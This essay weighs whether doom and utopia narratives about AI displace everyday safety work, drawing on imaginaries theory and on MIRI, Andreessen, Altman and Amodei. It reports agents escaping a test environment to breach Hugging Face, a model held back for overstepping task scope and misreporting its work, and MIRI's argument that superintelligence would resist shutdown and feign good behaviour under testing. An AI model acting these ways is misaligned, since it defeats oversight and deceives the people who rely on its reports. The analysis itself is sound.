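# Do doom-or-utopia stories about AI crowd out everyday safety work?

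## What the question asks and what would count as crowding out

Public discussion of artificial intelligence (AI) leans heavily on predictions that advanced AI may end humanity or permanently take control away from people, or that it will bring abundance, cures and growth without clear limit. Some scholars and journalists argue that these two predictions leave little room for the ordinary work of making AI systems safe. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) argues that forecasts of doom or utopia will always get more clicks than a description of AI as a useful tool that also churns out slop. Meanwhile, Ball writes, fraud, political deepfakes and breaches of artists' copyright are already here and need legislation.

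The argument predates the current AI boom. After fieldwork among developers in several European cities, Ustek-Spilda, Shklovski and colleagues (2019) argued in *Peril v. Promise* that talk which swings between peril and promise gets in the way of responsible design. They were writing about the Internet of Things (IoT), everyday objects fitted with sensors and network connections.

Two events in September 2026 illustrate the contrast between doom-or-utopia stories and everyday safety work. Early in the month, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI labs are gambling with people's lives (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He had previously worked at OpenAI, which, like Anthropic, builds some of the most capable AI models. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (research on getting AI systems to pursue the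 aims people intend), publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces Hubinger's post, which by then had 37 million views.

Three weeks later OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of test results. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explains in *‘Didn’t quite meet the bar’* (2026), a CNN text published by Egypt Independent, that the model had become less lazy but fell short on keeping to the scope of its task and on how it reported its work to users. A decision like that starts with an engineer who has a failed test and a launch date, and who has to choose whether to fix the fault, ship anyway or hold the release back.

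The claim is that news of the Coxon sort makes work like the engineer's scarcer than it would otherwise be. Supporting it requires evidence of cause and effect.

### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In the doom story, advanced AI may end or permanently disempower humanity. In May 2023 AI scientists and chief executives signed the best-known short form of this story, a statement that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" (quoted in Hoes and Gilardi, 2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*). The signatories listed that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

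In the promise story, advanced AI brings abundance, cures and growth without clear limit. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, wrote in 2024 that "everyone's life can be better than anyone's life is now". *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines this line as an example of a sociotechnical imaginary, which is a collectively held, institutionally backed and publicly performed vision of a desirable future reached through science and technology. Calling an account a "story" here does not imply that it is true or false, because either kind can crowd out useful work or lead to it.

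Everyday safety work consists of the routine tasks that keep a system from causing harm: testing, data checks, documentation, monitoring, handling user reports and fixing faults. Some of it is dull, such as confirming that a number in the training data represents what the team thinks it does. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a health-care model that used past medical costs to estimate how ill patients were. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had bias explicitly in mind.

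Another such task is checking that a test environment has no open connection to the outside. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had got out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. Many press reports said the AI had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, gave a more ordinary explanation, that the engineers had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking and accidentally left a route to the internet.

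Catastrophe testing, which checks whether a model could contribute to a disaster, has to be counted separately from everyday safety work to show whether one displaces the other. The line between them isn't sharp. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model, has sections on training data and internal deployment alongside assessments of biological, chemical and cyber capabilities. Once a company runs such assessments at every release, they become routine for the people who run them. A model that oversteps its task is a nuisance to customers today, but it is also the kind of failure that worries Coxon, who pointed to the OpenAI hacking when CNN asked him how extinction might come about.

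A decision is "situated" when the particular job, team, budget and deadline shape it. Ustek-Spilda and colleagues take the idea from the anthropologist Lucy Suchman. They use it to explain that people do not always act on their values because they make ethical decisions within power relations and constraints. Two engineers may care equally about a failed test, but they will probably act differently if one can postpone a launch and the other works for a subcontractor whose client wants the product on Friday.

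### A comparison with a world nobody can observe

A story crowds out everyday safety work when it causes people to do less of that work than they would have done otherwise, and crowds it in when it causes them to do more. If *R*₁ is the number of hours a team spends on everyday safety work while the story circulates, and *R*₀ is the number the same team would have spent without the story, then the story's effect is *R*₁ − *R*₀. A negative result means crowding out, and a positive result means crowding in.

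Researchers can observe only *R*₁. They have to estimate *R*₀ from a substitute, such as a control group, an earlier period or a similar company with a different culture, and most disputes about the evidence are about whether that substitute is suitable.

A complaint that extinction gets too much attention doesn't provide either number, and neither does a large fundraising total. Marcus estimates that people who warn of AI doom have raised perhaps close to a billion dollars. He may be right, but the money displaced everyday safety work only if some of it would otherwise have paid for that work. A donor who cares about extinction and little else might have given it to pandemic prevention instead, or kept it.

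A hypothetical team spends 100 hours a week on safety, 80 on routine tasks and 20 on other things such as long-term research. Without the story, it would have kept that split. Alarm about catastrophe then leads the company to ask for 40 hours a week of catastrophe testing. The table shows three possible outcomes.

| Case | Routine | Other | Catastrophe testing | Total | Routine share | Effect on routine work |
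|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the story | 80 | 20 | 0 | 100 | 80% | n/a |
| The company adds the hours | 80 | 20 | 40 | 140 | 57% | none |
| The total stays fixed | 50 | 10 | 40 | 100 | 50% | −30: crowding out |
| Routine work grows too | 95 | 20 | 40 | 155 | 61% | +15: crowding in |

If the company pays for the new hours, the routine share drops from 80% to 57%, even though no existing work has stopped. If the total stays at 100 hours, the testers have to come from existing work, and routine work loses 30 hours. The last row could happen if catastrophe testing forced the team to keep better logs and record what it changed between versions, and managers then funded that work for the whole product.

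The share of routine work falls in all three cases, including the one in which the story helped routine work. So a falling share of hours, papers, grants or headlines is by itself at most weak evidence of crowding out.

Comparing hours before and after the doom story is risky for a similar reason. Suppose the company was growing fast, and without the story the team would have reached 110 routine hours by the end of the year. Then 95 hours is a loss of 15, even though the count went up. The comparison can also suggest crowding out where there was none. If a team drops from 80 routine hours to 60 because the company cut its staff, the story may have had no part in it.

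In August 2026, OpenAI said that because it could not rule out that its coming model Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, it would expand safety testing and pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The announcement fits any of the three cases. To tell which one applies, we would need to know whether the extra testers were new hires or came off other jobs, and what happened to those jobs.

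Hours are a rough measure, since 50 hours of good tests can beat 80 of bad ones. Crowding out can also be the right choice, if the 40 hours prevent something worse than the 30 lost hours would have. People who argue about the doom story tend to confuse whether it displaces everyday safety work with whether the displacement is worthwhile.

### Four routes from a story to a team's week

A headline does not take an engineer off a task. Something has to carry the effect, and the literature offers four candidates.

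People argue most about whether public concern is crowded out. Hoes and Gilardi call the claim that attention to existential risk lowers concern about AI's present harms the "distraction hypothesis". If it did, companies and legislators would presumably feel less pressure over those harms, and companies could spend less on preventing them. Their three survey experiments, with 10,800 participants, tested only the first step, by measuring what people worry about after reading headlines, and did not measure anyone's work. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says the results weigh against a simple effect on individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention, which is about right.

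Research effort and money could shift even if the public's worries didn't, because a few funders and research leaders decide what gets done. Kroll and colleagues, drawing on earlier critics, describe the existential risk community as organised, influential and fixed on a narrow set of technical solutions. They object to framings of risk "from AI" above all when these draw attention away from how harm arises in real systems. Whether this leads to crowding out depends on whether total research effort grows. Researchers who switch from privacy to extinction risk leave less effort for privacy, but those who enter the field because of extinction risk may not reduce the effort spent on anything else.

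The meaning of "safety" could shift so that routine tasks no longer qualify. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a broad definition that counts any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They find that people in the field often say they accept this definition but then reserve the label for work on catastrophic risks from future systems and treat work on bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal. The label matters because a discipline's boundaries affect what researchers read, whom they work with and whom politicians invite as experts.

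The same narrowing can happen inside a company through its frontier safety framework, the published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that the developer picks the risk categories, sets the thresholds and then judges its own precautions sufficient. A harm outside the categories may get no test. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) adds a mechanism it calls trajectory neglect. Assessments that favour vivid catastrophes and single bad outputs underestimate harms that build up over months of use. A test that grades only the final answer of a conversation will miss such a harm, however many hours the team puts in. This route is harder to detect than the others because the hours can stay the same while the work covers less.

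Such stories could also weaken developers' own sense of responsibility. Ustek-Spilda and colleagues found that IoT developers who hoped technology, regulation or conscious consumers would solve problems tended to put off ethical decisions and leave them to others. Ball sees a version of this in the doom story, where describing AI agents as a natural phenomenon, like a virus, shifts attention from the company that left the connection open to the machine that used it. This counts as crowding out only if such talk changes what developers do, and a misleading newspaper report doesn't prove that it did.

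### Commercial pressure as the rival explanation

Routine safety work can shrink for reasons unrelated to stories about the future, because it costs money and delays products. Kroll and colleagues describe organisations in a constant rush, where incentives pull effort towards new functions and away from safety. In their example, business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around a new subsystem in the 737 MAX-8. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem's record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. Pilots did not learn of key differences, and fatal accidents followed.

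Frontier labs, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, face the same kind of pressure. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that OpenAI dropped its model just before its developer event, that some users promised to switch to Anthropic, and that trailing competitors have huge incentives to push past safety concerns. OpenAI still held the release back, three weeks into a wave of extinction headlines. This counts somewhat against a simple version of the crowding-out claim, but one release cannot establish crowding in, since nobody knows what the company would have done with fewer such headlines.

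The same change often fits several explanations. In April 2025 OpenAI downgraded manipulation and deception in its safety framework. One could read this as the doom story's influence narrowing the framework to catastrophes. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, wondered in Fortune (2025) whether the company was simply chasing revenue. An anonymous safety researcher told the magazine that the change seemed reasonable, partly because persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release.

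Tracking working hours can help distinguish the effect of doom stories from that of commercial pressure. If alarm about catastrophe draws effort away from routine safety work, catastrophe testing should grow while routine work shrinks, even where no launch is due, such as in a university group. If commercial pressure is the cause, both kinds of work should shrink as a launch approaches, with the hours going to new features, and this should also happen in firms where nobody discusses extinction. The best evidence would come from two teams with the same budgets, deadlines and competitors, only one of which takes the doom story seriously. If both teams spend the same number of hours on routine work, the story isn't crowding it out.

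The responsibility route needs a different check, because a developer who comes to see safety as somebody else's job may do less of it without doing more of anything else. Timing helps somewhat, since a drop in safety work that follows news coverage of doom or utopia suggests the stories caused it, while market pressure is the likelier cause if the drop tracks the release schedule.

The two causes may also be linked. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that extinction warnings can double as advertising for the technology's power, and Marcus thinks each new warning brings in more venture capital. Jackson, however, sees signs that investors have begun to react badly to safety talk. If the warnings attract the money that speeds up the race, the doom story contributes to the crowding out, even though the engineer notices only the deadline. But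 if companies would race just as hard without the story, removing it would not give the engineer any more time for safety work.

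## How a shared vision of the future is supposed to shape practice

The idea that stories about the future can change what engineers do comes largely from science and technology studies (STS), which examines how societies and their technologies shape each other. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim gave the idea its best-known form in 2009 with their theory of sociotechnical imaginaries. *Imagining imaginaries* (Nerlich and Morris, 2015) points out that "imaginary" is mainly an adjective in ordinary language. The theory uses it as a noun, and calling a vision an imaginary does not mean that the vision is false.

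In *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, the grant proposal behind their project, Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling say that imaginaries can shape technological design, steer public spending and justify who shares in the benefits. Anyone who argues that talk of doom or utopia displaces safety work relies on a similar causal claim.

### What makes a vision an imaginary

Jasanoff gave the definition its present wording in *Dreamscapes of Modernity* (2015), which she edited with Kim: "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that science and technology can bring about.

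A vision is "collectively held" only once other people adopt it and start working to make it real, according to *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries*, from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society. One person's forecast therefore doesn't qualify. The people who share the vision don't have to know each other. Richter (2026), in *Negotiating the future of AI*, traces this part of the theory to Benedict Anderson's account of nations as communities whose members have mostly never met.

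A vision is "institutionally stabilized" when an organisation has built it into lasting structures such as agencies, laws and budget lines. For Richter, this separates an imaginary from a narrative, which is mainly a matter of communication. She cites Bareis and Katzenbach's comparison of AI policy in the United States, China, France and Germany, which found that the four governments told remarkably similar stories about AI but had strikingly different imaginaries. Counting headlines about extinction or abundance will therefore reveal little about how any organisation spends its money.

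"Publicly performed" means that people with authority act out the vision in public, through speeches, demonstrations or advertising. The future must also be "desirable", at least to those who promote it, so the doom story does not fit the definition neatly.

Carrigan (2021), in *The voyages of concepts*, objects that a vision can meet each of these conditions to a different degree. A chief executive may perform a vision often and publicly without funding it, while a dull vision that nobody performs may govern thousands of jobs. Carrigan doubts that these two cases are the same kind of thing. The institutional condition matters most to whether doom-or-utopia stories crowd out safety work, because an engineer's hours depend on budgets and rules.

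### Nuclear power in the United States and South Korea

*Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2009) gives a worked example, comparing how the United States and South Korea imagined nuclear power. The US government presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might escape its makers' control and so needed effective "containment". In South Korea, the dominant imaginary was "atoms for development", an idea the state imported and worked into its scientific, technological and political practices.

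Both countries then faced the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 and the spread of the anti-nuclear movement. American regulators tightened their rules after Three Mile Island, while South Korea kept adding reactors after Chernobyl. The theory plausibly explains the difference. A government that has promised containment fails at its main task when a reactor melts down and then has to show that it is back in control. If reactors stand for national growth, an accident abroad is a weaker reason to stop building them.

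Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling saw a similar pattern in a South Korean stem cell scandal. In 2005 Hwang Woo-Suk, a celebrated scientist, turned out to have fabricated results. In one poll afterwards, nearly 70 percent of South Koreans still wanted to give his team a second chance if it had the "indigenous technology" it claimed. The three researchers argue that Koreans understood the ethics of the case and were judging it in light of national ambition.

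The imaginary may have shaped each country's response, but the nuclear comparison can't show how much. It uses each country as a stand-in for what the other would have done with a different imaginary, and the two differed in many other ways. South Korea was under authoritarian rule until 1987 and had little fuel of its own. American utilities had largely stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island, as costs rose and growth in electricity demand slowed.

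Interpretive comparison is meant to expose assumptions that people inside one culture no longer notice. It does not necessarily look for causal connections that hold across cases, according to *Methodological Pointers*, a guide for researchers from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society. Jasanoff and Kim wrote that the two imaginaries had "underwritten" the responses, which is a weaker claim than saying that the imaginaries produced them. A critic who uses the theory to show that a story takes hours away from safety work is using it for something it was not designed to do.

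A later dispute raises doubts about how widely South Koreans shared the national vision. Between 2003 and 2005, people in the rural town of Buan fought over a plan to put a nuclear waste repository there. *A Site of Bounded Imaginaries* describes how nuclear policy was made without these residents, whose own visions remained marginal. A "collectively held" vision may often be one held by the people who make the decisions. This is a bigger problem for a theory of national culture than for the question of crowding out, because a vision can change how engineers spend their time even if only their managers hold it.

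### From one person's idea to a job description

In the 2015 book, Jasanoff described four phases in the life of an imaginary: origins, embedding, resistance and extension. *Shaping the future* (Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, 2025) reviews 306 papers that use the concept, many of which show what happens at each phase.

An imaginary can start with one person who has access to power. Vannevar Bush ran the US Office of Scientific Research and Development during the Second World War. In July 1945 he published *Science, the Endless Frontier*, which called for a permanent public institution to support research. *Resources*, a guide to source material from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, credits the report with helping to put federally funded basic research at the centre of postwar America's vision of progress.

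Stephen Hilgartner calls visions "vanguard visions" when a small elite close to the technology promotes them before wider society has accepted them. Emilio Barkett, in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, adds that such a group claims the authority to define which futures are possible and which to avoid. Many of these visions never gain wider acceptance. Hendriks and colleagues describe work by Christiansen and Carton on Swedish plans to remove carbon dioxide from the air. Technical experts and some policymakers backed the plans, but wider society did not take them up, and they never became an established imaginary.

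Embedding is the phase in which a vision could start to displace routine work or add to it. Bush's idea reached this phase in 1950, when Congress created the National Science Foundation, with a budget and staff who decided which proposals to fund. Hendriks and colleagues cite Mutter's finding that research, consultation and regulation all help to embed an imaginary. Companies also help, as IBM and Cisco did when they promoted "smart cities" with a story of urban crisis and rescue by technology.

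Suppose the leaders of an AI company come to believe that their next model could help someone build a weapon. Embedding that belief would mean budgeting for tests of the danger, barring the release of any untested model, and hiring someone to run the tests. An engineer who has never thought about extinction would then do the work because it is her job. Promises can be embedded in the same way. If the company's plan assumes a product that will transform medicine by next year, employees who privately think the plan is absurd still have to work to its launch date. Surveys of what engineers believe can therefore miss an imaginary that shapes their daily work.

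Embedded visions also change when people put them into practice. Trautmansdorff and Felt studied digital border control in Europe, where repeated experiments and projects made a vision steadily more solid. The vision looked orderly in the laboratory but became, in their words, "distinctly distributed, messy, and contested" infrastructure.

Resistance covers protest and criticism as well as rival visions. Delina studied a dispute over coal in which a vision of secure domestic energy and economic growth met growing opposition from people who wanted a just and democratic transition. Resistance can also come from staff. Higham studied British trials of cell therapies, in which doctors who also did research saw themselves as "care-givers" rather than "profit-makers". They were uneasy when commercial priorities came before clinical needs, and the disagreement extended to practical choices such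 as whether to manufacture the therapy centrally or locally. Her study suggests that employees can keep their own sense of responsibility under an organisation's official vision, as these doctors did, although the institution's structure could still favour other priorities.

Extension occurs when an imaginary spreads to new settings, where people usually rework it. Pfotenhauer and Jasanoff traced how three countries adopted the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's innovation model. Britain confined it to a cluster around Cambridge University, Portugal turned it into a nationwide network, and Singapore made it part of a strategy of global alliances. If a university partnership changes this much between countries, a vision of AI is unlikely to affect a three-person device company the same way as a frontier lab.

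Hendriks and colleagues stress that a vision does not become an imaginary automatically or in a straight line. The phases help researchers decide where to look, but they are a poor guide to which visions will succeed. Sippel and Visser propose adding an imaginary's decline to the phases, since its material effects can persist. For example, a testing rule might stay in force long after the fear behind it has gone, or a launch schedule might remain after the optimism behind it has faded.

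### Promises that turn into deadlines

The sociology of expectations studies shorter-term forecasts. A standard reference, Borup and colleagues' 2006 paper, defines expectations as "real-time representations of future technological situations and capabilities". People use them to win attention, justify investment and get others to work towards the same technology. Barkett notes that a promise becomes more likely to come true when it brings in money and talent.

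Hendriks and colleagues use Meyer's research on "Industry 4.0", a German programme for connected factories, to distinguish expectations from imaginaries. Trade associations explained to their members what they needed Industry 4.0 for, and these expectations helped companies justify particular purchases. The imaginary was the broader vision of Germany's industrial future and social progress, which no single purchase could fulfil.

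The promise story affects engineers' everyday work fairly directly, through the expectations it creates. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) reports an argument by Bareis and Katzenbach that visions of AI create a "lock-in", in which investments require returns and promises have to be kept. Inside a company, that pressure can take the form of a release date. On this view, the promise story takes effect partly through commercial pressure, which had looked like a rival explanation for lost safety work.

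The doom story has no comparable timetable, since a forecast of extinction doesn't commit anyone to delivering anything by a set date. It is therefore more likely to affect a company's work through demands for extra tests from a regulator, a funder or a worried executive.

### The looser idea of a social imaginary

Before Jasanoff and Kim, the philosopher Charles Taylor had written about "social imaginaries", or how whole societies understand themselves. As Carrigan quotes him, he meant the ways people imagine their social existence, how they fit together with others, what they normally expect of each other, and the deeper norms beneath those expectations. The idea doesn't involve a technological project, official backing or a particular desired future. The communications scholar Robin Mansell applied it to the internet in *Imagining the Internet* (2012), which describes how the belief that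 markets should lead the internet's development competes with a vision of information as a shared resource.

Sociotechnical and social imaginaries require different evidence. To show a sociotechnical imaginary, a researcher needs to identify an institution that backs it. A social imaginary can consist of unwritten assumptions, which makes it easier to find in a start-up with no policy department. Ustek-Spilda and colleagues found that IoT developers hoped technology, regulation or conscious consumers would solve the problems. These three hopes fit the looser idea of a social imaginary well. Interviews can show that developers take such things for granted, but showing that an organisation has turned a vision into budgets and rules also requires examining them.

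### Companies in place of states

The 2009 theory was about states. Its definition referred to "nation-specific" projects, and its evidence came from national policy. By 2015 Jasanoff had extended it to corporations, social movements and professional societies, and the Harvard programme's list of examples includes IBM, Apple, Greenpeace and engineering as a profession.

Barkett asks what justifies applying the theory to an AI company, which has no electorate, territory or police. He answers that the theory depends on what an imaginary does, and that the source of the authority behind it is secondary. A chief executive who addresses an essay to humanity, like a government that addresses a science policy to its citizens, recruits people into a vision, sets the terms on which they can imagine the future, and presents one institution as its proper steward. Governments are more accountable, however,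 because voters can remove them.

A sceptic could reply that such essays are ordinary business communication, meant to support the company's valuation and keep regulators calm. Barkett accepts this explanation but finds it incomplete because it treats the company's interests as fixed in advance. He argues that the essays help create the role of "authorized steward" whose interests they then appear to express.

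This is a reasonable case for using the same vocabulary, but it leaves open how strong a company's imaginary is compared with a state's. A state can pass laws, raise taxes and run agencies that last for decades, while a company can drop a vision after one bad quarter. But a company controls its own staff more closely than most governments control anyone, because it sets their tasks, pay and deadlines. The theory may therefore work better inside a frontier lab than in the country around it.

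### Whether doom can be an imaginary

Nobody who tells the doom story wants it to come true, so it doesn't strictly meet the definition of an imaginary. But CASTAC (2024), in *Distraction Free Reading*, quotes another passage from the 2015 book in which Jasanoff adds "(or of resistance against the undesirable)", which may allow for it. CASTAC's example is the Dutch faith that engineers can handle whatever the sea does, a vision that includes both the threat of flooding and the dike.

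According to the Harvard programme's guide to sources, Western governments have regularly coupled appeals to science with "negative imaginaries" of crisis or of falling behind other nations. For example, President Kennedy promised a Moon landing after the shock of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite.

The doom story is best treated as the dark side of an imaginary. "AI may kill everyone" implies no particular course of action by itself. It starts to direct money and work once somebody joins it to a future people want, such as powerful AI under reliable control or a world that has decided not to build it. These two futures call for quite different work, so a study of "doom" talk in general may average over opposite effects.

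Jasanoff and Kim's original case includes a fear of this kind. The American state imagined nuclear power as a technology that could run out of control, and itself as the institution that would contain it. If that vision had the influence they ascribe to it, it supported licensing, inspection and safety rules, which are similar to everyday safety work. The theory's founding example therefore suggests that such fears encourage everyday safety work at least as much as it suggests that they crowd it out.

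Oldenburg and Papyshev treat warnings of existential risk as an imaginary. They compare it with the imaginaries of accelerationists, who want AI development unleashed, and of critical scholars, who focus on present harms. Using one text from each camp, they argue that all three imaginaries can narrow the options policymakers consider. The texts show what each writer assumes, but one text can't establish that a vision is collectively held or that an institution has stabilised it. Oldenburg and Papyshev also describe imaginaries as "rhetorical frames". The Program on Science, Technology and Society at Harvard distinguishes the two in *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, saying that imaginaries are less explicit, less tied to a single issue, and often involve the active use of state power.

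### What texts can show about work

Much of the research on AI imaginaries analyses documents written mostly by people in senior positions. Barkett acknowledges that close reading can show how an essay works but not how its audience receives it. An engineer may find the chief executive's essay inspiring or may never have read it. The Harvard programme warns that official texts favour the imaginations of elites, and recommends interviews and observation to connect what people say with what they do.

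Bacchi (2022), in *Sociotechnical imaginaries and WPR exploring connections*, worries that the concept of sociotechnical imaginaries makes belief look more uniform than it is, and asks which "collective" does the imagining. Carrigan makes a similar point about competition inside organisations. A political party has factions within factions, and each may want a different future. A frontier lab, with its sales department and safety team, is probably at least as divided.

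His sharpest objection concerns circular reasoning. Jasanoff holds that a personal vision becomes an imaginary when a community adopts it. But if the only sign of adoption is that the vision has spread, then calling it communal doesn't explain why it spread. Studies of crowding out can have the same problem, because a researcher who infers a company's imaginary from its budget can't then use that imaginary to explain the budget.

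Jasanoff answers some of these criticisms. She writes that several imaginaries can coexist in one society, "in tension or in a productive dialectical relationship". This partly answers the charge of uniformity, but Carrigan replies that Jasanoff allows for competition only between imaginaries, not within them. Jasanoff defends the threshold of communal adoption because without a threshold every prediction would count as an imaginary. Carrigan understands why she wants one but thinks hers is too vague to work. Richter finds the concept useful but agrees that its methods remain unclear and vary considerably between studies. Richter suggests that researchers record who promotes a vision, why they call it desirable, how far off they place it and whom it would affect.

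Hendriks and colleagues advise treating imaginaries as descriptive tools rather than fixed entities. That is sensible and makes the concept safer to use, but it weakens the claim that imaginaries shape practice. A manager, a funding rule or a release date can move an engineer from one task to another in a way that a descriptive tool cannot, and researchers can put a date on each. They could record what a company's leaders say about the future, check whether budgets, test requirements and job advertisements change afterwards, and do the same at a similar company whose leaders talk differently.

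## What the doom and promise stories about AI say

People who tell the doom story and people who tell the promise story usually both expect AI to outdo humans soon at most mental work. They disagree about whether anyone will be able to control it and what people would lose if it were delayed. Their reasons affect how useful each side finds routine safety work.

### The case for doom

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has studied how to control advanced AI for about two decades. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) introduces its case to general readers. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene soon and forcefully.

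The argument starts from how quickly computers pass human skill once they get near it. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, went from knowing nothing about the game to outplaying every human in three days. So AI that matched people at everything would probably soon become superintelligent, or far better than people at everything from science to war. To finish long, complicated jobs, such a system would have to keep pursuing its goal despite obstacles. Companies want that persistence because it makes AI useful, but it would also lead the system to resist anyone who tried to switch it off or change its goal.

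MIRI argues that developers also can't reliably choose the goal. Developers don't design a modern model's workings by hand. An automatic process adjusts the model until its output scores well, and nobody fully understands the result. Evolution similarly gave people a taste for sugar, which helped them eat well until they invented junk food. A superintelligent system with a slightly wrong goal would still try to get energy, materials and control, and humans would be in its way. MIRI compares humans to crabgrass on a building site, which builders destroy without malice.

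MIRI's argument about testing bears most on everyday safety work. Engineers usually make a system safe by letting it fail, finding the fault and trying again. MIRI thinks this method breaks down with superintelligence, because the first serious failure could also be the last. Testing in a sealed environment wouldn't prove the system safe, since a capable system could behave well until it had a real chance to seize power. If MIRI is right, we would learn little about the systems it fears from a thousand extra hours of product testing. Those hours could still prevent plenty of harm from the products, which MIRI doesn't deny. Some of its evidence that models can deceive people comes from tests that Anthropic and the evaluator Apollo Research ran in 2024.

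MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch" for the most advanced AI projects. Governments would track the specialised hardware, confine the work to a few monitored sites and agree on who could order a shutdown. MIRI says this would also help with smaller accidents, such as AI systems that get stuck in a loop and slow the internet down.

The extinction statement of May 2023 gives no argument. Its organisers kept it to one sentence because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, according to the preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) is more balanced. It calls action on the harms AI already causes "crucial", and it quotes the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, who wanted the industry and governments to address the risk of extinction while also dealing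 with misuse and misinformation. But most people who came across the statement probably read only the sentence about extinction.

### The case for promise

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) argues that everything good depends on economic growth. Growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations are shrinking in rich countries and resources run out, so he concludes that only technology can keep growth going forever. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that inventors keep about 2% of the value they create, while the rest goes to everyone else.

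Andreessen calls AI a "universal problem solver". He expects it to prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and much else, and he calls deaths that a delayed AI would have prevented "a form of murder". Like MIRI, he argues that developing AI at the wrong pace will kill people, but he thinks the mistake is caution rather than haste.

Andreessen denies that he is a utopian and says he believes in "not Utopia, but also not Apocalypse". A column in Fortune ran under the headline *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (Meyer, 2023). The headline is fair, because in the manifesto Andreessen also looks forward to a population of 50 billion or more and to physical goods as cheap as pencils.

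In his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days" (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days' away*). Three thousand days is a little over eight years. He also promised each person a team of virtual experts and each child a tutor for any subject (*Sam Altman's The Intelligence Age*, 2024).

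Altman is confident because deep learning, the training method behind current models, has worked. He thinks AI now needs energy and cheaper computing power. heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"* reports his warning that if AI stays scarce, countries might go to war over it and the rich might keep it for themselves. Both could happen, but his solution to each is to build more chips and power stations, which OpenAI already wanted.

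Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, followed in October 2024 with a much longer essay. He expects powerful AI to speed up biological discovery at least tenfold, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. On that basis he forecasts cures for most cancers and a doubling of the human lifespan. He also names five limits that would still slow AI down, including the speed of physical experiments, missing data and human behaviour.

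In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei also explains that he spends so much time on AI's risks because he sees them as "the only thing standing between us and" a fundamentally positive future. For anyone who accepts this, believing the promise story is a reason to fund safety work.

### What close reading can and can't show

Oldenburg and Papyshev compared MIRI's text and Andreessen's manifesto with a 2022 statement of research philosophy from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which represents critics of AI's present harms. They read each text for its view of the future, society, technology and people's power to change course.

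| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired future | Humanity survives | Unlimited growth and abundance | Technology serves marginalised communities |
| What is wrong now | Labs don't take the danger seriously | Regulators and pessimists obstruct builders | Elites control research and profit from inequality |
| Technology | Could bring progress, but may escape control | Can solve every material problem | Is political, and people may refuse to build it |
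| Who can change course | Governments acting together | Entrepreneurs in free markets | Communities and grassroots movements |

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts are deterministic, because each treats a certain future as fixed unless people adopt the author's remedy. That stretches the word, since a doctor who says an infection will kill you without antibiotics does not treat your death as fixed. MIRI devotes the last part of its text to how governments could avert the catastrophe, and Andreessen quotes the physicist David Deutsch saying that the future is open.

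The last row of the table is more useful. Each text gives the power to change course to a different group, but never to the engineers who test and repair a product. A reader could finish all three without learning that such work matters. But Oldenburg and Papyshev say they can't explain how these ideas reach policymakers, and they recommend interviews to find out. How a manifesto would affect an engineer's daily work is also unexplained.

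In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett compares Altman's essay with Amodei's and finds four rhetorical moves in both. He calls the first "self-exemption", in which the author distances himself from hype and then makes enormous claims. Amodei, for example, criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets, then forecasts the defeat of most disease. Both men also present advanced AI as the next step in history. Altman puts an Intelligence Age after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, which leaves out the decisions companies made to build it.

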